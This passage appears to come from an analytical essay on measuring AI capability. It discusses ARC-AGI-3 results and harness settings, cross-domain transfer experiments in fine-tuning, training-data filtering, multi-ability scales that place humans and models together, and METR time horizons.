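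The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player must explore to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of them. Scores depend on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. Each action gives the player a little experience, so a system that needs fewer actions has learned more from each one.

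Models improved on this test very quickly. The 7.8% and 30.2% in this table come from the technology news site The Decoder, and the September result from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Time (2026) | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, at release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Before late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

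Astra's 62.7% comes from the Standard harness. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long histories, and Astra scored 99.9%.

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the second one, which makes it harder to say what the test measures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize's description of the second harness mentions only memory features, which would help in any long task. Most of the points Astra lost on the Standard harness therefore seem to come from poor memory between turns and not from a failure to understand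 the games.

Different settings make comparisons between developers less fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar memory settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder reports a score of 38.3%, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5. If 38.3% is triple the original score, the original was about 13%, not the 7.8% on ARC Prize's test, so the two models' results probably aren't directly comparable. Chollet told The Decoder that developers could use different settings if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

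### Better learning or a familiar kind of test

One explanation for the rise is that models have become more efficient learners. With the second harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The baseline is fairly demanding because it is the median for people who finished the level, excluding those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games. It also observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and using them to plan its moves.

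The comparison covers only one kind of efficiency. Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, while the human players had no scratch pad. The run also cost about $17,300, enough to pay people for roughly 1,350 attempts at a game. Chollet's formula includes experience but not money, so the cost doesn't matter by his definition, though it might matter to someone choosing between a model and an employee.

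The other explanation is that developers trained their systems in the skill of playing the test's type of game. The number of actions measures only the experience a system gains during the test. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, much of its experience came before the test and isn't counted. Astra would then resemble System B in the sorting example, but the test would make it look like System A. Specialised systems had already shown that developers can prepare a system for this type of game. One of them scored 63.1% on the public games in May, according to self-reported results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, when no general model had passed 8% on the official test.

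Memorising the public games can't explain Astra's score, because ARC Prize tested it on games that had not been released to the public. Skill at one game may help little with another. In an earlier experiment reported by The Decoder, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness built by hand for a known game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Astra must have something that works across many games, such as the habit of testing each control before making a plan. Whether to call such a habit intelligence or a trained skill depends on how far it extends beyond this kind of game.

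The board game differs from ARC-AGI-3 in almost every respect, since it has a long rulebook, uses text and cards, and takes a person two to four hours to play. Models also began to improve with practice at it within a few months of the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. Training on one format is unlikely to explain both improvements, although training on many kinds of games could. So models have probably become better at learning during a task, at least in games. Neither test shows that they need less training beforehand, and without knowing the training data nobody can say whether their overall efficiency in Chollet's sense has improved. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most other problems.

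### When performance is enough

A practical reply to Chollet is that only performance matters for use and risk. A company that wants working software doesn't care how the model learned to program, and a model that can break into a network is dangerous even if it memorised every step. Chollet accepts part of this, since he considers task performance an appropriate measure when the system's whole purpose is to do the task exactly as specified. A safety threshold for a fixed list of cyberattacks fits this description, and a domain gap is the right measure of how far a system is from that threshold.

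The reply is weaker when the tasks can change or the system can practise. Epoch AI points out that tests before release may miss a dangerous capability that a model could learn afterwards. Suppose two models each score 7 on such a test and the threshold is 10, so both have a domain gap of 3. If practice adds five points to one model's score and nothing to the other's, only the first will cross the threshold. Evaluators could still measure this difference as performance, but they would have to let the models practise first.

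Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and propose to replace the idea of intelligence with that of *generality*. They see no need to assume that a hidden property called intelligence exists, or that a fixed set of tasks can represent it. If $f(t)$ is a model's performance on task $t$, they define its generality as the average performance over the range of tasks $Q$ that it might face:

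$$E_G = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f(t)].$$

Part of their case is that rankings on the first two ARC-AGI versions differ from rankings on Chatbot Arena and on practical tasks such as answering questions about code. The mismatch with Chatbot Arena is weak evidence, since people's preferences are a doubtful measure of capability. The mismatch with practical tasks is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use ARC-AGI scores to predict a model's usefulness than for Chollet, who never claimed that a fast learner would already be skilled at everything.

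Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average can hide important differences, so they add a second measure. They plot success against task difficulty and calculate the curve's spread, $S$. A low spread means that a model succeeds on tasks up to some difficulty and then fails, which makes it predictable. The second measure of generality is $1/S$. These made-up models face tasks with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10:

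| Model | Success | Average | $1/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Uneven | 50% at every difficulty | 50% | 0.15 |
| Perfect | 100% at every difficulty | 100% | 0.11 |

The measure distinguishes between the first two models, which have the same average. But it gives the perfect model the lowest generality of the three, because success on hard tasks widens the spread, so the measure is useful only for comparing models with similar averages.

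A more basic limitation of the average is that somebody has to choose $Q$. If $Q$ contains only today's common tasks, a developer can train for them one by one, and the resulting general score has all the problems Chollet described. If $Q$ includes tasks that nobody has thought of yet, a model can do well only by learning them or by transferring skills from elsewhere, so evaluators are again measuring something very close to what he calls intelligence.

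## Does training in one domain raise ability in others?

Benchmark correlations can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, but experiments on transfer between fields can help. Researchers change what a model learns in one field, keep everything else as similar as possible, and then test the model in other fields. Three of the four views make different predictions about the results:

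| View | Train one domain | Remove one domain's data | Leave one domain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general score | Every domain improves | That domain gets worse only if the others do | It improves with the rest |
| Domain skill follows general capability | Every domain improves, at its own rate | That domain gets worse only if the others do | It improves at its own rate |
| A separate scale for each domain | Only that domain improves | Only that domain gets worse | It stays the same |

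Most researchers would accept something between these pure forms of the views. The fourth view, that skill scores don't measure intelligence, implies no firm prediction about these experiments, which measure only skill.

### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran one of the clearest tests. They started from a *base model*, meaning a model before the extra training under study, and trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the copy learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The base model was Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

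| Benchmark | Type of task | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
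| HaluEval | Recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics. But SFT damaged programming and instruction following, while RL left them the same or better.

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues defined a *Transferability Index*. They calculated each benchmark's gain as a fraction of its starting score, averaged these gains within each group of benchmarks, and divided:

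$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain elsewhere}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

On tasks that need little reasoning, such as the last three in the table, the index was +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for SFT. On other reasoning tasks, the paper reports 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT. These last two figures don't match the published scores, which give about 84 and 86 and so leave RL with no advantage on this group. (The reported RL average on these tasks, 60.0, is also wrong. The four scores average 51.0.)

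One benchmark, ACPBench, accounts for most of both values. The base model scored 10.7% on it, so a rise to 65.4% counts as a gain of more than 500%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and obtained 54.3%. The two teams may have scored the test differently, but the difference suggests that the base model could often solve the problem and failed to give the answer in the expected form. With 54.3% as the starting score, the index for other reasoning tasks would be about 14 for RL and 4 for SFT.

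*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a base model scored 13% on MATH-500 and its trained versions scored 55 to 65%, although their training included no questions from that test. Part of this gain came from learning to write answers in a form the scoring program could read.

CoQA has a similar effect on the tasks that need little reasoning. Without it, the index drops from 29 to about 5 for RL but changes only from −41 to −37 for SFT. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this SFT run damaged these unrelated abilities and that RL mostly avoided the damage, but much weaker evidence that RL on mathematics improved them.

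Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for models that others had released. On tasks that need little reasoning, it was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. But seven of the SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from base models. A model that already follows instructions well has more ability to lose in further training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence than this larger comparison.

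SFT may do more damage because it changes more of the model's behaviour. Huan and colleagues compared how much each kind of training shifted the model's next-word probabilities. On MATH500, the shift was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for a copy trained by SFT on shorter solutions. On IFEval, the shifts were 0.019 and 0.283. In one example, a resignation email, RL changed the ranking of 14 words or word fragments and SFT changed 158, many of which came from mathematical reasoning and were out of place in an email.

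### Working out a transfer ratio

The Transferability Index is one version of a *transfer ratio*, the gain elsewhere divided by the gain in the trained domain. Its value depends heavily on how one measures a gain. Cheng and colleagues repeated the RL experiment with almost the same problems. Their model's MATH500 score rose from 75.5% to 87.4% and its LiveCodeBench score from 29.4% to 35.3%, which gives three quite different ratios:

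| Measure of gain | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to the starting score | 15.8% | 20.1% | 1.27 |
| Percentage points | 11.9 | 5.9 | 0.50 |
| Points on a latent scale | 8.1 | 2.7 | 0.33 |

By the first measure, training on mathematics helped programming more than it helped mathematics. The last row uses the logistic formula from the first section, with an assumed slope of 0.1 for both tests. It is probably the fairest of the three measures because it corrects for scores bunching near 100%. But the ratio would be higher if MATH500 had a steeper slope than LiveCodeBench.

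A relative measure is also unreliable when the gain in the trained domain is small. The copy that Huan and colleagues trained on shorter solutions improved least in mathematics, by an average of 18% compared with 176% for the copy trained with RL. Its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, by far the highest of the three, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics.

The ratio determines how training in one field changes the two gaps. Suppose that a target is 20 points ahead of a model in every field, that mathematics is one of five equally weighted fields, and that the other four all have the same transfer ratio $\tau$. If mathematics gains $x$ points, then

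$$\text{fall in the maths gap} = x, \qquad \text{fall in the general gap} = \frac{x\,(1 + 4\tau)}{5}.$$

With the gain of 8.1 points from the example:

| Transfer ratio | Maths gap | Gap in each other field | General gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.33 | 11.9 | 17.3 | 16.2 |
| 0 | 11.9 | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The single-score view predicts the first row, and separate scales predict the third. At a ratio of 0.33, training removes 40% of the maths gap but only 19% of the general gap. At −0.25, the gain in maths cancels the losses in the other four fields, so a general score would show no change even though the model is much closer to its target in maths and further from it in the others.

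### Why repeated experiments disagree

Cheng and colleagues' results show that a transfer ratio isn't a fixed property of a pair of fields. They gave the same mathematics problems and the same kind of RL to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, with these changes in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
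| GPQA Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ToolUse | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Gemma had already received instruction training and gained little in mathematics, so its changes elsewhere may have little to do with mathematical skill. But the results also differ from those of Huan and colleagues even for the same base model. Scores on IFEval and HaluEval rose slightly in the first experiment and fell by almost seven points each in the second.

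The length of training may explain part of this, since Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Cheng and colleagues for 200. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened as RL on mathematics went on. After 100 steps, accuracy was up 1.74 points on mathematics and down 0.31 points on other tasks. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a result in between, with RL on mathematics preserving other abilities better than SFT does but producing only limited gains outside mathematics.

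For SFT, longer training seems to have the opposite effect. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked mathematics solutions for one pass through the data, and found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. They then trained it for eight passes. Scores in other fields often fell at first but recovered, and ended well above their starting point:

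| Benchmark | Base | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% |

Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues had both stopped after one and a half passes, so they may have measured SFT near its low point. But longer training also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The improvement also depended on the model. Qwen3 14B improved broadly, while Qwen3 1.7B, trained on the same data, gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Poor solutions in the training data also hurt performance. After training on short solutions of mixed quality, the larger model's LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4%.

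The order of training matters too. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone, while a model trained on mathematics first scored 2.5 points higher than the science-only model. Transfer also depends on the field being tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science benefited from reinforcement learning in other fields, while logic, simulation and tasks with tables mostly needed training of their own. The proposed reason is that the first three are well represented in models' initial training text. If so, training in another field partly brings out what a model has already learned, and there is less to bring out in an unfamiliar field.

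Cheng and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by method and compared the model before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of different methods per question, in up to 16 attempts, fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model had used three methods, and after RL it always used the same one, a binary search. They suggest that RL makes a model favour the methods that worked in training. This helps on other tasks where the same methods work and hurts on tasks that need the methods it now neglects. However, 12.7% of the solutions after RL used a method that hadn't appeared in the base model's attempts at that question, so RL may not only choose among familiar methods. (With 16 attempts, a rare method could also have been missing by chance.)

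On AIME 2024, RL raised the share of problems that Qwen solved in a single attempt from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 27 of the 30 and the trained one 25, although a difference of two problems could be luck. Much of the single-attempt gain probably came from choosing a good method more reliably, so a gap between domains may partly reflect that kind of reliability.

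### Specialist models and their own base models

Training on mathematics starts with a general model and adds practice. Developers of specialist models do the same on a larger scale, for instance by training a general model further on medical articles. To find out what this achieves, one has to compare the specialist with its own base model. A comparison with another company's model combines two differences:

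$$\text{specialist} - \text{rival} = (\text{specialist} - \text{own base}) + (\text{own base} - \text{rival})$$

Only the first bracket measures the effect of specialising. The second includes differences in size, earlier training data and everything else the two companies did differently.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, made this comparison for ten medical language models. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the specialist can put its base model at a disadvantage, and they counted a difference only if it was statistically significant. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the medical model did better or worse than its base:

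| Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | 3 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | 0 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | 3 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The medical models got worse more often than they got better. Some of these losses came from failing to answer in the required form. When the researchers restricted the models' output to an answer letter, the share of losses on medical knowledge tests without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. The medical models did better when both models received further training on each test's practice questions, but their average advantage on medical knowledge was only 1.6%.

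Of the seven models tested on medical knowledge, only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost against its base model both with and without worked examples. Yet Jeong and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B, a general model, outranked it on a leaderboard of medical tests. Medical training had helped BioMistral-7B's base model, but that base was weaker than Llama-3-8B, so someone who looked only at the leaderboard might wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

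Medicine may still be separable from general capability despite these results. The base models may already have been trained on many of the same articles, in which case further training on them would add little. The models are also old, built on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Gains over the base model were much larger in the newer mathematics comparisons, perhaps because long worked solutions and rewards for correct answers teach a model *how* to solve problems as well as more about the subject.

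### Removing a subject from the training data

If a base model has already read most of what a specialist would learn, removing that material is a better test of separability than adding more. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents likely to contain dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that has both beneficial and harmful uses. They gave every model the same amount of text, so the filtered models didn't simply train for less time. This table compares the unfiltered model with the one that had the weaker of two filters:

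| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio Robust (dual-use biology) | 43.55% | 33.87% | −9.68 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 45.70% | 44.74% | −0.96 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.55% | 76.66% | +0.11 |
| LAMBADA (reading comprehension) | 51.87% | 54.10% | +2.23 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.22% | 55.84% | +0.62 |

Guessing would give 25% on the biology test, so the filter removed about half of the score above chance. The average of the four general tests rose by half a point. Even the small fall on MMLU may not reflect a loss of general ability, since four of its subjects overlap with biology. If all 57 subjects had equal weight, a drop of about 14 points in those four would account for the whole fall.

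O'Brien and colleagues tried to measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also checked whether the filtered model was just less used to multiple-choice questions. Extra practice on that format, without the filtered material, raised both models' scores by about two points and barely changed the gap between them.

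The two models differ clearly in dual-use biology but hardly at all in general capability, which neither the single-score view nor the fitted-curve view predicts. Based on a general score alone, we would have expected them to be about equal in dual-use biology. However, the test covers factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly measure what a model could help someone do in practice.

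In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested models of very different sizes and found that filtering medical content out of the training data held back larger models more in medicine than smaller ones, although larger models might be expected to work out the missing knowledge from related material. They removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other abilities for the same loss of medical skill. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the largest filtered model in medicine.

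### Facts, tool habits and reasoning methods

Facts seem to be the easiest to separate from general capability. Filtering removes them with little effect on other scores, and training in another field rarely adds them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics changed Qwen's and Gemma's scores on HEAD-QA, a set of exam questions for healthcare specialists, by less than one point each. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that reasoning learned through RL helps much less with general questions than with problems whose answers a program can check.

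Reasoning methods transfer much better. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game requires trial and error but teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its GPQA Diamond score rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. Training on real mathematics problems with brief final solutions raised the AIME 2024 score to only 17.0%. The habit of exploring, checking and backtracking probably transferred from the game to the other tests. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that RL on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%.

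*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) examined why a model trained with RL on mathematics alone also improved on commonsense and science questions. The internal features linked to these gains were largely the same across five tasks, and disabling them lowered performance. This supports the idea of a shared ability, but training in one domain doesn't help in every other domain. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles improved performance in mathematics but not in programming.

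Evidence on tool habits, such as when to search and what to do with the results, is limited. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics lowered Qwen's score on ToolUse and raised Gemma's, while SFT cut Qwen's from 30.9% to 4.1% and Gemma's from 43.3% to 9.3%. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model that had to find its own study material for mathematics problems later gained 1.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information. Models given fixed material did worse than the base model. This suggests that tool habits improve when a model practises them, even in another field, but a 1.7-point gain is weak evidence for a general rule.

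Practical training can also leave other skills intact. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) used RL to improve a model at building applications, and the model maintained its scores on five other benchmarks, including mathematics and long-document reasoning. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics using RL and found that they maintained their scores in logic and programming. A system can therefore move closer to the target level in one domain while its gaps in others stay about the same, which fits a separate scale for each domain better than a single scale of ability.

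All these experiments used open models, most of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders don't have the base models or training data for the largest closed models, so they can't make the comparison that Jeong and colleagues recommend. The nearest substitute is the comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, but those two models may differ in much more than their cybersecurity training. The trends with model size are also inconclusive. Ren and colleagues found that reasoning methods transfer more in larger models, while Rathi and Radford found that missing knowledge hurts larger models' performance more, so both general capability and separate domain gaps could matter more at the frontier. A developer could provide much better evidence by training two models that differ only in whether one domain's data is included, and publishing both sets of scores.

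## Can one scale hold both a model and its target?

Transfer experiments compare models with each other. Comparing a model with a human group or a policy threshold is harder, because scales like the Epoch Capabilities Index infer both model ability and test difficulty from models' scores. Placing people on such a scale only works if the tests that are harder for models are also harder for people.

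A single scale often can't hold both a model and its target. Skilled non-specialists score 98% on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and 22% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and many models have had the opposite pattern. A hypothetical model might score 25% on the puzzles and 70% on the science questions. On a logistic scale, a score above 50% means that ability exceeds difficulty, so the non-specialists' scores require the puzzles to be easier than the science questions, while the model's scores require them to be harder. No choice of abilities or slopes can satisfy both.

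*Where's my ten minute AGI?* describes the same mismatch in ordinary computer work. People complete about 73% of the simple tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, with a median time of about 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. But AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

One way to remove the conflict is to drop the tests that cause it. Researchers who added human groups to a single-scale version of the Epoch index left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. The remaining tests produce a consistent order, but this discards much of the evidence that people outperform models at anything.

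### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, the same researchers published a version that gives every test-taker four abilities. They fitted nine groups of people alongside the models, from average humans to committees of domain experts. In outline, the expected score on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{expected score} = c_b + (1 - c_b)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_{b1}\theta_1 + a_{b2}\theta_2 + a_{b3}\theta_3 + a_{b4}\theta_4 - D_b)}}$$

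Here $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the test-taker's abilities, $a_{b1}$ to $a_{b4}$ are the weights the benchmark gives them, $D_b$ is its difficulty, and $c_b$ is the score from guessing. A version with two abilities is enough to show how this helps. Suppose a person has 3 units of puzzle ability and 0 of knowledge, a model has the reverse, every test has a difficulty of 1, and guessing scores nothing:

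| Test | Weight on puzzles | Weight on knowledge | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 | 0 | 88% | 27% |
| Science exam | 0 | 1 | 27% | 88% |
| Mixed test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% |

Both orders now fit. The last row also shows that the formula lets a strong ability make up for a missing one, which many real tasks don't allow. Someone with no relevant knowledge could pass the mixed test through puzzle ability alone. The researchers tried a formula in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge.

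The data are sparse for a model with this many unknowns. Scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, compared with about a fifth of Ho and colleagues' original table, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without added assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required more expert human groups to be at least as good as less expert ones on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. They also assumed that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, but allowed exceptions where the data contradicted this. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes, and the fit predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

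The runs still disagreed about where the people belong. Six gave one answer and four gave another:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in six runs | Best models in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average humans, below domain experts | Below average humans |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA Diamond, WMDP | Above every human group | Nearly the same |
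| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every human group |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but not tested on the main benchmarks | No forecast |

On the agentic axis, the four runs placed the human groups an average of 2.71 units lower than the other six did. That is more than eight times 0.33 units, the level below which a model's uncertainty in ability generally had to fall for the researchers to use it in their forecasts. On the science axis, the difference was only 0.04 units. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the fact that six of the ten runs agreed is not a reason to believe their answer.

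The agentic axis may be so unstable because the list of human scores has no results for any of the three benchmarks that best define it. People took related tests such as OSWorld, but their estimated position on this axis has to come mostly from those few results and from the ordering assumption. Similarly, the forecast for Fluid Intelligence puts models at the level of domain experts by spring 2027, but the list has no domain experts' scores on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define that axis.

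The results also date from late August, just before ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Human experts may no longer lead on this axis.

### Which people set the target

The science axis is the most stable of the four, but the size of the gap there still depends on which people one chooses. On GPQA Diamond, the best model in the dataset scored 94.6%. The last column uses the simple logistic formula with an assumed slope of 0.1:

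| Human group | Score | Model's lead (percentage points) | Model's lead (latent scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled generalists | 21.9% | 72.7 | 41 |
| Domain experts | 81.2% | 13.4 | 14 |

The lead over generalists is about three times the lead over experts on the latent scale, and more than five times in percentage points. Even the figure of 41 is doubtful, because the questions have four options and the generalists scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Once the formula allows for guessing, their score doesn't correspond to any finite position on the scale and shows only that the test is far too hard for them.

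"Generalist" is also a misleading name for this group, whose members had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields. A biologist can be a domain expert on one question and a generalist on the next, so the gap between a model and "human level" has no fixed size, even when the model is compared with only one person.

On some tests, a single person represents a human group in the index. The generalist score of 40% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark comes from a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics. The expert score of 90% comes from a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither score is strong evidence about mathematicians in general. The choice of people to represent each group also affects sandwiching experiments, which need tasks on which a model performs better than non-experts but worse than experts.

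Models can outscore domain experts on these tests without being superhuman scientists. On WMDP's chemistry questions, chemists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, probably because the test rewards recall across a whole field, while a chemist works in a small part of one. Every model since 2023 is above the human groups on the science axis, including models that could not have carried out a research project. Exam scores can't show whether today's models can do original research.

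### Working time as a common unit

Another approach is to set a task's difficulty without using models' scores. ADeLe does this with a written rubric, and time horizons do it with the time a person needs for the task. METR's method uses a logistic curve like the earlier ones. Leaving out an allowance for guessing, a model with a time horizon of $h$ completes a task that takes a person time $t$ with probability

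$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The model's ability is now $\log_2 h$ and the task's difficulty is $\log_2 t$, so one unit on the scale is a doubling of task length. The slope $\beta$ is about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

This gives a target a position even if no model has come near it. If the target is a task of length $T$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the domain gap is $\log_2(T/h)$ doublings. For an eight-hour target and a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success, the gap is three doublings. At 80% success, the same model's horizon is only about 12 minutes, so the gap is 5.3 doublings.

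To see how horizons differ between fields, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
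| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

If software horizons kept doubling every four months, they would have grown about 13-fold between July 2025 and October 2026, and the absolute values would be out of date. The differences between fields are more useful, if they have lasted. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. This fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

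That comparison is less precise than it looks, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and assumed a slope of 0.6 instead of measuring one. OSWorld also reports that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined, so a better tool for clicking could have lengthened the horizon considerably without better planning or reasoning. Inaccurate clicking would not explain the short horizons on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

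### When longer tasks aren't harder

Working time is a good measure of difficulty only if models fail more often on longer tasks. Long programming tasks tend to involve many steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the result. But a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because video length has little effect on accuracy.

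METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger effect of video length. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video contain the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. People can skip through a video, so its length is also a poor guide to how long they work.

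Price is no better as a substitute for time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with how much a job paid.

The link between length and difficulty can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, it seemed strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed short questions almost as often as long ones. The remaining failures may then come from faulty questions or missing facts, and a horizon no longer has a clear meaning.

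### Whose time counts

The choice of human group also affects estimates of working time. For the AIME, a three-hour mathematics exam with 15 questions, METR estimated how long each question should take and divided that time by the success rate it assumed for a strong student, roughly among the top 250 in the United States. These rates ranged from 98% on the easiest question to 10% on the hardest. The hardest question should take about 24 minutes, so it counts as a task of about four hours. For a student who solves it 90% of the time, it would count as 27 minutes. If this were the hardest question a model could solve, the model's horizon would be about nine times longer using the first student's times than using the second's.

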